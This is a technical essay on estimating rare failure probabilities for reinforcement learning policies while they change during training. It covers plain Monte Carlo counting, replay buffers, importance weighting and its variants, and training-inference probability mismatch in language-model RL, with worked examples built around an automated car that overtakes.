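# Estimating the Probability of Rare Failures While a Reinforcement Learner's Policy Changes

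## Failure probability, replay buffers, and which policy the number describes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the learner, or agent) acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Researchers have used the method to control robots, to play Go and to train the language models behind current chatbots. Some of these systems can fail in ways that an average score hides. A simulated car that completes nearly every lap may still hit a wall once in a thousand laps, and someone has to estimate that rate before a real car is driven on the road.

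Engineers have long estimated small failure rates, such as those of bridges in earthquakes and aircraft in turbulence. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because the learner's policy changes while it gathers data. Its record of past failures therefore covers a long series of different policies, most of which nobody intends to use, so an estimate from that record can be statistically sound but describe the wrong policy.

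### Policies, episodes and failures

A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment, and an action is what the learner does there. A policy is the rule, usually random, by which the learner picks an action in each state. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode, and the full sequence of states and actions in it is a trajectory. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to the field, treats "trajectory", "episode" and "rollout" as synonyms, as do many papers. It writes the probability of a trajectory τ under a policy π as a product:

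P(τ | π) = ρ₀(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The term ρ₀(s₀) is the chance of starting in state s₀. Each π term is the chance that the policy picks the action taken at that step, and each P term is the chance that the action leads to the next state in the trajectory. Changing the policy changes only the π terms, so trajectories from an old policy can carry information about a new one.

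*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a failure as any violation of a stated safety property, such as a rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The failure probability is the expected value of an indicator that equals 1 when the system fails and 0 when it does not. Here, p(π) is the probability that one episode under policy π ends in the specified failure.

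Estimating p(π) differs from searching for failures, which Corso and colleagues call falsification. A tester may find a hundred failures and still not know how often the system fails in ordinary use, because the search targeted conditions where failures were likely. Their definition also assumes that the system under test stays fixed while only the disturbances around it vary, but a learner's policy changes during training.

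The same neural network can define more than one policy, and those policies can have different failure probabilities. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to drive in a simulator. With the same weights, the agent failed about half as often when it always took its most likely action as when it drew actions at random from its own probabilities. The failure probability also depends on the starting conditions. The agent had trained on tracks with sharper turns than those of the test, so its crash rate in training would have been misleading about the test tracks even if its policy had never changed.

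### The overtaking example

For example, suppose an automated car's old driving policy overtakes in 20% of episodes, and its new policy, made more cautious by further training, overtakes in 0.2%. Under either policy, the car overtakes at most once per episode, each overtaking ends in a crash with probability 0.05, and nothing else causes a crash. Each policy's failure probability per episode is therefore its overtaking rate multiplied by 0.05.

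| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with an overtaking | 20% | 0.2% |
| Chance of a crash in an overtaking | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Failure probability | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Crashes expected in 10,000 episodes | 100 | 1 |
| Episodes needed for 10% relative error | 9,900 | 999,900 |

Using the constant 0.05 for both policies assumes that they have the same crash rate per overtaking. This holds if the policies differ only in how often they overtake. If the new policy also left more room when it pulled out, the crash rate per overtaking would fall too, and the old data would contain no direct evidence of how much.

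### What plain counting costs

The last row of the table comes from the simplest way of measuring a failure probability: freeze the policy, run n independent episodes and divide the number of failures by n. Statisticians call this crude or standard Monte Carlo, and its error follows from a short calculation. Let Yᵢ be 1 if episode i fails and 0 otherwise, and let the estimate be

p̂ = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Yₙ) / n.

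Each Yᵢ has mean p, so p̂ has mean p as well. That makes the estimate unbiased, meaning correct on average over repetitions of the whole data-gathering procedure. Since Yᵢ only takes the values 0 and 1, its square equals itself, and its variance is p − p² = p(1 − p). The variances of independent terms add, and dividing a sum by n divides its variance by n², so p̂ has variance p(1 − p)/n. The relative error is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true probability:

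√(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np)).

*Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) derives the same expression and solves it for the number of episodes, n. When p is small, a relative error of δ requires about 1/(pδ²) episodes. With p = 0.0001 and δ = 0.1, the exact figure is 0.9999/(0.0001 × 0.01) = 999,900, or about a million. Since np is the expected number of failures, the relative error is roughly one over the square root of that number. A hundred expected failures give an error of about 10%, and four give about 50%, for any small p. A smaller p means that it takes more episodes to see the same number of failures.

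We divide by p because an absolute error means little at this scale. An estimate of zero is within 0.001 of every failure probability below 0.001, yet it doesn't help someone choose between a risk of 0.0005 and a risk of 0.00001. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) points out that for tiny p, plain counting will most likely output exactly zero unless n is huge, and that zero is a large error relative to any positive p.

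An unbiased estimate of the crash probability is right on average, but most individual estimates can still be badly wrong. If the new driving policy's true crash probability is 0.0001 per episode and an engineer runs 10,000 episodes, the chance of seeing no crash is 0.9999 to the power 10,000, or about 37%. In that case the engineer reports a risk of zero. The chance of exactly one crash, which gives the right answer, is also about 37%. In the remaining 26% of cases, the engineer sees two or more crashes and reports at least double the true risk.

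The same arithmetic applies to the humanoid agents that Uesato and colleagues tested. The median agent of five fell once in 110,000 episodes, after training for just under 300,000. A tester who counts falls would need more than 300,000 episodes, more than all of training, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. Estimating the failure probability by counting to within a factor of three, at 95% confidence, took about 510,000 episodes. To get a trustworthy reference value, the team ran 20 million episodes, which brought two standard errors to within 20% of the estimate. This is consistent with the formula, since one fall in 110,000 episodes gives about 180 falls in 20 million and a relative error of about 7%.

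The accuracy of plain counting does not depend on the number of random inputs or the shape of the set of failures, as Beck and Zuev stress. More sophisticated methods lack this advantage. Counting also needs no model of why the system fails. Any other estimate of p should agree with the counting estimate wherever counting is feasible.

### What a replay buffer holds

Running a million episodes is often infeasible, but by the end of training a learner has already produced a great many. A replay buffer stores the past experience that a learner trains on. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual form, which holds a fixed number of the most recent transitions. A transition is a single step, consisting of a state, the action, the reward and the next state. When the buffer is full, each new transition replaces the oldest one.

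The standard example of a replay buffer is the million-transition buffer of the Atari-playing Deep Q-Network. That learner updates its network once every four steps, so the oldest data in a full buffer come from a policy 250,000 updates out of date. At a fixed update rate, a larger buffer holds data from older policies. *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step*, a 2023 paper, sets the capacity to 250,000 transitions, the total number of interactions in the experiment, so the buffer never discards any data.

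A replay buffer of a million transitions holds only about 1,000 episodes if each lasts 1,000 steps, as episodes can in the humanoid task. If a policy that fails once in 110,000 episodes generated all of them, the buffer would have less than a 1% chance of containing even one failure. Any failures in such a buffer therefore very likely came from earlier, weaker policies.

Until recently this was mostly a concern for robotics and games. The dominant methods for training language models discard each trajectory after one update (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). That is wasteful when the model has to act in the world. Training a search agent on 128 questions, with eight attempts at each and up to five searches per attempt, can take over 5,000 retrieval calls per iteration. Ma and colleagues therefore keep whole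 episodes in a buffer, with the probabilities that the logging policy (the one that generated the trajectory) gave to its actions. They also warn that even one update can substantially shift the output probabilities of a model with billions of parameters. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) deals with this by deleting every rollout beyond a fixed age and mixing the rest with fresh ones.

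Age is only a rough guide to how much an old policy differs from the current one. Fedus and colleagues point out that a learner may cycle through a small set of policies, so old data can match the current policy better than recent data do. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) describes a filter, used in language-model training, that checks how far the current policy has moved from the one that produced the data. The filter rejected older groups of rollouts much more often, but it also rejected some of the very newest. Discarding all data past a certain age therefore does not leave a sample from the current policy.

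Suppose the car's buffer holds 10,000 episodes, all from the old policy, with about 2,000 overtakings and 100 crashes. The raw crash rate is 0.01, with a relative error of 10%. This is an excellent estimate for the old policy but a hundred times too high for the new one. More episodes from the old policy would make the estimate more precise without correcting it for the new policy.

Adding new episodes to the buffer corrects the estimate slowly. Suppose episodes from the new policy have replaced 9,000 of the 10,000 in the buffer. The 9,000 new episodes contribute 0.9 expected crashes, and the 1,000 old ones still contribute 10, more than nine tenths of the total. The raw rate is therefore 0.00109, about eleven times the new policy's risk.

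Training can make a policy less safe, so the raw rate from old data is not a reliable upper bound on the current risk. If training had made the car bolder, so that it overtook in 20% of episodes instead of 0.2%, the buffer of 10,000 earlier episodes would contain about one crash and understate the new risk a hundredfold. Uesato and colleagues tested 50 versions of a humanoid agent, taken from evenly spaced points in training, for 160,000 episodes each. Reliability did not rise steadily, and the final version was not robust. Some of that unevenness may be noise, since an agent that falls once in 110,000 episodes would fall only once or twice in such a test, and two of the 50 never fell. Even so, the results do not support assuming that a later policy is safer.

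### Three targets for one estimate

"The failure probability of the learner" can mean at least three things, and an estimate that is unbiased for one may be far off for another. Let πᵢ be the policy in force during training episode i, for i = 1, …, n, and let πₙ₊₁ be the policy the learner holds after episode n.

The simplest target is the risk of a frozen checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy at one point in training. If the choice of checkpoint did not depend on the data behind the estimate, its risk is a fixed number, and an unbiased estimate is one that would average out to that number if the data-gathering were repeated many times. The new driving policy meets this condition if the engineer had it before the 10,000 old episodes were run, or obtained it from an unrelated source. Episodes that the engineer runs after saving the checkpoint also meet the condition, but episodes that influenced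 the checkpoint do not. The condition also fails if someone compares many checkpoints and keeps the one with the best record. In the comparison of 50 humanoid agents, 36 had no failures under plain counting by the end of the evaluation, so anyone who picked one of those and reported its observed failure rate would have reported zero.

The risk of the current learner, p(πₙ₊₁), is itself random, because repeating the training with different random numbers produces a different policy. Suppose that half of all training runs produce a car that overtakes in 0.2% of episodes, with a risk of 0.0001, and the other half produce a car that overtakes in 2%, with a risk of 0.001. A procedure that ignored the data and always returned 0.00055 would be right on average over repeated training runs, but it would overestimate the risk of the cautious cars by a factor of 5.5 and underestimate the risk of the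 others by a factor of nearly 2.

A decision about one particular car therefore requires an estimate that meets a stricter condition, which is that it must be correct on average over repeated measurements of that same fixed learner. Fresh episodes meet this condition if the engineer freezes the policy before collecting them. Episodes from training generally do not, because the failures among them partly shaped the learner.

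The remaining target is the average risk over training:

(p(π₁) + p(π₂) + … + p(πₙ)) / n.

The raw failure rate is an unbiased estimate of the average risk across the policies that were run, however the learner adapts. The earlier data and the learner's own random choices determine the policy πᵢ before episode i begins. Given these, the episode fails with probability p(πᵢ), so Yᵢ − p(πᵢ) has mean zero, and so does the sum of these differences over all episodes. The episodes don't need to be independent. Suppose the car drives 10,000 episodes under an old policy that crashes with probability 0.01 and 10,000 under a new one that crashes with probability 0.0001. About 101 episodes will end in a crash, a rate of 0.00505. That matches the average of the two risks, but it is about fifty times the risk of the policy now in the car.

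For the estimate to be right on average, every episode has to be counted once, and the number of episodes has to be set in advance. A buffer that drops or favours some of its contents does not guarantee the first condition. If the engineer instead stops at the first crash and reports one divided by the number of episodes so far, the average report for the old policy is about 0.047 instead of 0.01, because early crashes produce very large values.

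Someone who trains on real roads may well care about the average risk over training, since it determines how many crashes the training will cause. But that average is seldom the number people need when deciding whether to deploy.

In *Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Adaptively Collected Data*, Madhow, Qiao and colleagues (2023) study the general form of the problem, in which each logging policy can depend on all the trajectories before it. Most earlier theory assumed independent trajectories from a single logging policy. They cite self-driving data as a natural example of the general case, because people intervene and engineers keep revising the policy. They prove one error bound for a target policy (the policy whose value or risk is wanted) that the analyst fixes beforehand. A second bound holds for all deterministic policies at once, so it also covers a policy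 chosen after seeing the data, but its main term has an extra factor that grows with the square root of the number of states.

For a fixed target policy, the practical question is how to estimate the failure probability p with far fewer than a million fresh episodes. *Safe Start* (2026) quantifies the gain that rare-event methods aim for. Plain counting has a variance of about p per episode. A successful method reduces this to about p², up to a logarithmic factor, so the required sample size grows only logarithmically as p shrinks.

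Reweighting estimates the failure probability from existing trajectories. It multiplies each recorded failure by an importance weight, which is the trajectory's probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. Importance splitting runs new episodes, copies those that come closer to failure, and multiplies the estimated probabilities of passing from each stage to the next. This avoids waiting for an ordinary episode to run all the way from its start to failure, but the basic method requires the policy to stay fixed throughout.

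## Reweighting old trajectories to a fixed policy

Importance weighting uses the automated car's 100 or so old crashes to estimate the crash probability of its new policy. It counts each recorded crash as a fraction of a crash, or as several, depending on how likely the new policy was to produce the same trajectory.

### The weight of a trajectory

Let π be the target policy and πᵢ the logging policy of episode i. Written out in full, the importance weight of a trajectory τ is

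wᵢ(τ) = [ρ₀(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · …] / [ρ₀(s₀) · πᵢ(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · πᵢ(a₁ | s₁) · …].

The starting probability ρ₀ and every transition probability P appear both above and below the line, with the same values, so they cancel. The weight is therefore a product of action-probability ratios, one per step:

wᵢ(τ) = [π(a₀ | s₀) / πᵢ(a₀ | s₀)] · [π(a₁ | s₁) / πᵢ(a₁ | s₁)] · …

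An engineer can compute this without a model of the traffic, using only the probability that each policy gives to each recorded action. For a language model, where each action is the choice of one token (a word or part of a word), this takes little compute. Han and Hu (2026) point out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that one pass through the network scores every token of an existing response, which is typically much faster than generating a new one.

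The cancellation assumes that the environment has not changed. If the old episodes took place in summer and the new policy will drive in winter, the P terms differ, so the weight is wrong. The log must also contain everything the policy's choice depended on, or nobody can compute π(a | s) afterwards.

The estimate is the weighted average of the failure indicators:

p̂ = (w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₙYₙ) / n.

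Suppose the car decides once per episode whether to overtake, and the two policies agree on everything else. Each crash then has weight 0.002/0.2 = 0.01, since all the other ratios are 1. A hundred crashes in 10,000 episodes give 100 × 0.01/10,000 = 0.0001, the correct risk. Multiplying every crash by the same constant doesn't change the relative error, so it is about 10%, the same as for the old policy's crash rate. Counting crashes in 10,000 episodes of the new policy would give a relative error of about 100%.

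### Why the estimate stays unbiased while the policy changes

A single policy produced all the old episodes in this example. During training, a crash in episode 40 may change the policy that drives episode 41. The episodes therefore depend on one another, but the weighted average is still unbiased.

Let Hᵢ₋₁ stand for the history before episode i, which determines πᵢ. Given the history, episode i is an ordinary draw in which each trajectory τ has probability P(τ | πᵢ). Let Y(τ) be 1 if τ ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The mean of the episode's term, given the history, is a sum over all trajectories:

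E[wᵢYᵢ | Hᵢ₋₁] = Σ P(τ | πᵢ) · [P(τ | π) / P(τ | πᵢ)] · Y(τ).

The factor P(τ | πᵢ) cancels, which leaves

E[wᵢYᵢ | Hᵢ₋₁] = Σ P(τ | π) · Y(τ) = p(π).

The logging policy has dropped out. Each term therefore has mean p(π) whatever the history was, and so does the average of n terms.

For example, suppose the learner overtakes in 20% of episodes until it crashes, and in 0.2% afterwards. Before the crash, an episode fails with probability 0.01 and a failure has weight 0.01. After the crash, an episode fails with probability 0.0001 and a failure has weight 1. The product of the probability and the weight is 0.0001 in both cases.

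The deviations wᵢYᵢ − p form a martingale difference sequence, meaning that each has mean zero given the past. *The Adaptive Doubly Robust Estimator for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (2020) uses the same property for experiments that change their treatment probabilities as results come in. The property also makes the deviations uncorrelated, even though they are dependent. For two episodes i < j, the history before episode j determines the deviation of episode i, and the deviation of episode j has mean zero given that history, so their product has mean zero. The variance of p̂ is therefore the sum of the deviations' variances divided by n², as it is for independent episodes.

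### What the proof assumes

The proof treats p(π) as a constant, so the target has to be fixed in advance or chosen independently of the data. Montenegro, Mansutti and colleagues show in *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence* (2025) that the guarantee can fail with just two trajectories if the learner uses the first to choose the target. Their unbiasedness result also assumes that the logging policies are independent of one another's data. That assumption is stricter than necessary for a fixed target and the plain average, because the proof above allows each logging policy to depend on all earlier episodes.

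The cancellation also divides by P(τ | πᵢ), which must not be zero. Every failing trajectory that the target can produce must therefore be possible under every logging policy, which is called the support condition. Suppose 5,000 of the 10,000 episodes came from a policy that never overtakes. Those episodes contribute nothing, and the expected estimate is 0.00005, half the true risk. The condition usually fails when a logging policy always took its most likely action, because it could not have taken any other.

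Safe trajectories do not need this coverage because their terms are zero. *Efficient Multi-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2025) proves the equivalent result for expected reward: a sampling policy may leave out an action if the target policy's expected reward after that action is zero.

The log must also record the probabilities with which the old policy actually chose its actions. If the recorded probabilities are wrong, the expected estimate is p times the average, over the target policy's failures, of the path's true probability under the old policy divided by its recorded probability. For example, if the log gives the old policy's overtaking rate as 0.2 when it was 0.25, the estimate is 25% too high on average, and more data will not correct it.

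As with the raw failure rate, the number of episodes must not depend on their outcomes, and each episode must enter the average exactly once. If some episodes are drawn from a buffer more often than others, the estimate needs a further correction.

### When old data are better than new data

The old episodes worked well in the example because the old policy crashed more often, in the same way as the new one. A formula makes this precise. Suppose a single logging policy, π₁, produced all n episodes. Since Y² = Y, the mean square of one term is

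E[(wY)²] = Σ P(τ | π₁) · w(τ)² · Y(τ) = Σ P(τ | π) · w(τ) · Y(τ),

because multiplying P(τ | π₁) by w(τ) gives P(τ | π). The last sum is p times the average weight of a failure, with the failures drawn from the target policy. Write this average as E[w | failure]. Subtracting p² gives the variance of one term, and dividing by np² gives the squared relative error of the estimate. Therefore

n × (relative error)² = E[w | failure] / p − 1.

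With w = 1, this is the formula for plain counting. In the overtaking example it gives 0.01/0.0001 − 1 = 99, so 10,000 episodes have a relative error of √(99/10,000), just under 10%. Old episodes give a more accurate estimate than the same number of new ones when E[w | failure] is below 1, which means that the old policy took the target's failing paths more often than the target does. If training had instead raised the car's overtaking rate from 0.2% to 20%, each old crash would have weight 100. The formula would then give 100/0.01 − 1 = 9,999, so 10,000 old episodes would have a relative error of 100%, compared with 10% for 10,000 new ones.

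The average weight is taken over the new policy's failures, which may differ from the failures in the log. Suppose half of the new policy's risk of 0.0001 comes from overtaking, with weight 0.01 as before, and half comes from late braking, which the old policy did a thousandth as often as the new one. The average weight is then about 500, and an estimate from 10,000 old episodes has a relative error of about 2,200%. The log would contain a late-braking crash only once in 2,000 repetitions. In almost all the others, the engineer would see about 50 crashes of equal weight and report half the true risk, with an apparent error of about 14%.

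General measures of how much two policies differ do not show this. Montenegro and colleagues note that the variance of the weight equals the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of distance between two distributions. *Off-policy Learning for Multiple Loggers* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2019) uses the mean square of the weight to bound the mean square of a weighted loss. In the original overtaking example, the mean square of the weight over all episodes is about 1.245, nearly all of it from safe episodes, while the mean square of wY is 0.000001. The bound is more than a million times too large because it does not depend on how rare the failures are.

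### Long episodes

The policies in the overtaking example differ on one decision, but in a long episode they may differ slightly at every step, and the trajectory's weight multiplies the probability ratios from all of those steps.

Suppose that at each step, given everything before it, the square of π(a | s)/π₁(a | s) averages 1.05 under the logging policy. Even a small policy change can produce this value. For example, it is about what results when the logging policy chooses evenly between two actions and the new policy chooses them 61% and 39% of the time. Each step multiplies the mean square of the weight by 1.05, so the mean square is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, after 100 steps and more than 10²¹ after 1,000.

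If these differences are unrelated to the failure, E[w | failure] equals the mean square of the weight. Reweighting 100-step episodes then takes about 131 times as many episodes as counting failures under the new policy. Estimating a risk of 0.0001 with a relative error of 10% would take about 131 million episodes. Han and Hu describe the same problem in language models that take long sequences of actions, where the product of the ratios can span several orders of magnitude and a few samples can dominate the average.

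Some of this noise is avoidable. Liu and colleagues use a version of the estimator that multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to when that reward arrives. If the log continues after the failure, an engineer can likewise stop multiplying at the step where the failure occurs. The estimate stays unbiased because the later ratios average 1 given what came before. With the growth rate above, the product of the ratios for a failure at step 30 has a mean square of about 4.3 instead of 131.

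Another shortcut, using only the ratio of the last action, does not give the failure probability. Han and Hu show that weights for single tokens, which are common in language-model training, correct the choice of action in each state but leave the states distributed as under the old policy. If the last action before each crash is a braking decision that both driving policies make in the same way, its ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at the old policy's 0.01, which is a hundred times too high.

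### Self-normalised, clipped and pooled weights

Several modified weights reduce the variance but usually add some bias. The table gives the factor that multiplies each recorded failure before the terms are added. C is a cap that the analyst chooses.

| Weight | Factor for a failure in episode i | Bias for a fixed target | What the logging policies must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | wᵢ / n | None | Each policy: all the target's failures |
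| Self-normalised | wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ) | Shrinks roughly as 1/n for one logging policy | Each policy: all the target's trajectories, safe ones included |
| Clipped | min(wᵢ, C) / n | Downward or none | Each policy: all the target's failures |
| Pooled | P(τ \| π) / (P(τ \| π₁) + … + P(τ \| πₙ)) | None if the logging policies do not depend on the data | All policies together: all the target's failures |

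Self-normalising divides by the sum of the weights instead of n, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 1. For one logging policy and large n, the bias as a fraction of p is approximately (E[w²] − E[w | failure])/n, where E[w²] is the mean square of the weight under the logging policy. In the overtaking example this is (1.245 − 0.01)/10,000, or about 0.01%, and the relative error stays close to 10%. Self-normalising helps little here because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the number of crashes.

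Self-normalising can fail badly where plain weights work. If the old policy always overtook, plain weights are still unbiased, because the old policy could produce every crash that the target can. In this case, 5% of episodes end in a crash, each with weight 0.002, so the estimate is 0.0001. But all the weights are equal, so self-normalising gives the raw crash rate of 0.05, which is five hundred times too high. The error arises because the log contains none of the target's many episodes without overtaking, so the weights sum to far less than n.

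Clipping replaces any weight above C with C. Since every term is zero or positive, this can lower the expected estimate but never raise it. For the car that training made bolder, each crash has weight 100, so with a cap of 10 the estimate averages 0.001 when the true risk is 0.01. Its spread relative to its mean stays the same, because clipping shrinks every crash's weight by the same factor. Clipping helps more when a few extreme weights cause most of the variance and the failures with those weights account for little of the risk.

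Training code often clips ratios from below as well as from above. Han and Hu describe a common rule in language-model training that keeps each token's ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, such a rule would raise the weight of each old crash from 0.01 to 0.8 and the new car's estimated risk from 0.0001 to 0.008. *Beyond Precision* (2026) calls unmodified weights infeasible for training on long responses because the weights' variance is too high. It describes capping and masking, which gives some samples zero weight, as ways to reduce variance while adding bias. That bias may be acceptable in training if the updates still improve the policy, but it is not acceptable in a risk estimate.

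### Pooling the denominators

With several logging policies, one unsuitable policy can make the plain average very inaccurate. Suppose 5,000 episodes came from the old driving policy, which overtakes in 20% of episodes, and 5,000 from a very cautious one, which overtakes in 0.02%. The target still overtakes in 0.2%. A crash under the old policy has weight 0.01, and a crash under the cautious policy has weight 10. We expect only 0.05 crashes in the cautious episodes, but a single crash there would add 0.001 to the estimate, ten times the true risk. The relative error of the combined estimate is about 224%. Leaving out the cautious episodes would reduce it to 14%.

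Multiple importance sampling avoids this by dividing by the average probability of the trajectory across all the logging policies:

w̄(τ) = P(τ | π) / [(P(τ | π₁) + … + P(τ | πₙ)) / n].

The dynamics still cancel because every term contains the same dynamics. In the example, the two logging policies overtake in 10.01% of episodes on average, so each crash has weight 0.002/0.1001, or about 0.02, whichever policy produced it. This reduces the relative error to 14% without discarding any data. This choice is called the balance heuristic, and the survey *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025) describes it as the most studied way of combining several sampling distributions.

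The estimate is unbiased if the logging policies and the number of episodes from each are fixed in advance. Across all episodes, a trajectory τ appears with average probability (P(τ | π₁) + … + P(τ | πₙ))/n. Multiplying by w̄(τ) cancels this average and leaves P(τ | π), so the sum over failing trajectories is again p(π). Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020) point out in *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies* that this needs a weaker support condition, since only the policies together have to cover the target. If half of the episodes come from a car that never overtakes, pooling doubles the weight of each crash in the other half, which removes the error plain weights would make.

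Pooling also limits the largest weight when some episodes come from the target policy. Montenegro and colleagues show that if the target produced N of the n episodes, no weight exceeds n/N. Adding 1,000 new episodes from the target to 9,000 old ones caps every weight at 10. Unlike clipping, this adds no bias when the counts are fixed in advance.

The balance heuristic is also close to optimal when every policy supplies many episodes, but this guarantee is weak for a learner that changes its policy often. Tong, Li and Sheng (2026), in *Importance Sampling Done Right with Off-Policy Data in Fully-Utilized LLM RL Systems*, quote a theorem from Art Owen's textbook on Monte Carlo methods. It guarantees that the heuristic's variance exceeds that of any other weighting in the same class by at most p² × (1/m − 1/n), where m is the smallest number of episodes from any one policy. With at least 100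 episodes from each policy, the extra squared relative error is at most 0.01. If the learner changes its policy after every episode, m is 1, and the bound allows an extra squared relative error as large as the entire squared relative error of plain counting when one failure is expected. Kallus and colleagues cite a more useful result for this case, which is that the pooled estimate never has a higher variance than the plain average when the data sets have fixed sizes.

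The simple proof fails when later policies depend on earlier outcomes. The denominator for episode 1 includes the policy of episode 2, which may depend on whether episode 1 ended in a crash. Given the past, the weight is therefore not a fixed function of the trajectory, so the cancellation fails.

A two-episode example shows the resulting bias. Suppose the learner overtakes with 20% probability in each episode, but lowers this to 0.2% in episode 2 if episode 1 ends in a crash. The target policy overtakes with 0.2% probability, so its true crash risk is 0.0001.

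- With probability 0.99, episode 1 is safe and both policies overtake in 20% of episodes. A crash in episode 2 has pooled weight 0.01.
- With probability 0.01, episode 1 ends in a crash. The two policies now overtake in 10.1% of episodes on average, so the crash has pooled weight 0.002/0.101, or about 0.0198.

The pooled estimate averages about 0.000149 over all outcomes, which is 49% too high. The crash makes the learner cautious, which shrinks the denominator and nearly doubles the crash's own weight. Plain weights give an average of exactly 0.0001, the true probability.

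This bias can vanish as the data grow. Biswas and Zhu (2026), in *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers*, study an analyst who buys observations from a fixed set of logging policies, choosing each purchase based on earlier results. They prove that the pooled estimate has the usual large-sample normal distribution if the proportions bought from each policy converge. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Estimator from Non-stationary Logging Policy* (2021) reaches a similar result when the average logging policy converges. In its experiments, weighting by that average was more stable than weighting by each policy separately. Both results concern problems with one decision per episode. A learner that keeps changing over long episodes may not meet their conditions, and with few failures the large-sample approximation may be inaccurate.

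Montenegro and colleagues prove bounds on the bias when a learner reuses its own past trajectories. They modify the pooled weights and show that the total error in the estimated direction of improvement stays small with high probability. This is enough for their goal of training with fewer new trajectories, but it does not make the estimate unbiased.

Analysts can also compute a separate estimate for each logging policy and combine them, giving more precise estimates a larger share. The combined estimate remains unbiased if the shares are fixed, but generally not if they depend on variances measured in the same data. Kallus and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating the shares on one part of the data and applying them to another. When failures are rare, a policy with no recorded crashes has a measured variance of zero, so variance-based shares would give its estimate all the influence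 and produce a combined risk estimate of zero. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (2021) proposes non-uniform shares for data in which the logging policy drifts away from the target over time. In the paper's experiments, these shares reduced overall error but introduced a small bias in finite samples.

### Policies that change in mid-episode

So far, each episode has had one logging policy, but in many current systems for training language models, a single trajectory can come from more than one. Responses vary greatly in length, and if the trainer waits for the longest ones, most of the hardware stands idle. Tong and colleagues report that utilisation then typically falls below 30%. Systems such as Kimi k1.5, AReaL and PipelineRL therefore interrupt unfinished responses, load the network's new weights, and let the updated model continue from the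 same point.

Plain weights remain unbiased if each ratio uses the policy version that actually produced the action. The argument is the earlier proof applied to single steps. Let V(s) be the probability that the target policy, starting from state s, goes on to fail, and let V(s, a) be the same probability after action a. If version v of the policy is in force, the reweighted mean over its next action is

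Σ πᵥ(a | s) · [π(a | s) / πᵥ(a | s)] · V(s, a) = Σ π(a | s) · V(s, a) = V(s).

Each action's weight is its probability under π divided by its probability under the policy version that drew it, so the version's probability cancels when we take the expectation over that action. Repeating this from the last step back to the first shows that the expected weighted failure indicator is p(π), however many times the policy was updated during the episode. The system must fix the policy version before it draws each action, and the timing of an update must not depend on what happens later in the episode.

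The log therefore has to store the probability of each action as the system generates it. Suppose it stores only the policy version that started the episode, and an update during the episode lowers the probability of a later action that the failure requires from 0.5 to 0.25. The denominator computed from the stored version is then twice the true one, so each such failure gets half its correct weight.

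Pooled denominators are harder to apply here. Tong and colleagues explain that two responses to the same prompt may have reached the same point under different policy versions. To calculate the pooled probability, an analyst would need the chance that each version was in use at that point, which depends on the timing of the whole computer system. They suggest that responses of similar length have approximately the same mixture of versions, so an analyst could pool within such groups. Risk estimates made this way need care, because length is itself an outcome of the episode and may be related to failure. The same concern applies to using only the responses that have finished by a certain time, since long ones will be under-represented.

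Updating the policy mid-episode may even reduce the variance, because the later actions come from a policy closer to the current one. Tong and colleagues argue this in a companion post, *Justifying Importance Sampling with Sliding Latest Policy Trajectories* (2026), and cite PipelineRL's measurements. The advantage applies when the target is a recent policy, since an earlier checkpoint may be closer to the version that started the response.

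### Recorded probabilities in language-model training

Even when the log stores every version correctly, the stored probabilities may not be the ones that produced the tokens. Training systems generally use one program, the inference engine, to generate text quickly and another, the training engine, to compute updates. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two engines give the same token different probabilities, even with the same network weights, because they differ in numerical precision and order of calculations. *QaRL* (2026) therefore treats the engines as separate policies.

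The differences are usually small, but not always. In *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), the average gap in token probability was small in each training batch, but the gap reached 1.0 for some tokens. A gap that large means one engine gave the token a probability near 1 and the other gave it a probability near 0. If the inference engine generated the token and the log holds the training engine's near-zero probability, that one entry can multiply the trajectory's weight by a huge factor.

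Small errors in the recorded probabilities also matter, because they multiply across tokens. If every recorded probability in a 5,000-token response is 0.1% too low, the weight is too high by a factor of 1.001⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 148. Independent errors in random directions partly cancel, but errors of about 1% per token would still typically change the weight by a factor of about two.

The remedy is to store the inference engine's probability for each token when it generates the token, which Han and Hu also require. Some training methods instead multiply two ratios, one comparing the new policy with the old policy in the training engine and the other comparing the old policy in the two engines. The training engine's old probability cancels from the product, so a risk estimate never needs it. The estimate has to multiply the ratios for all tokens in the response. *Rethinking Training-Inference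 Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* notes that the ratio for one token does not correct the distribution of the text before it.

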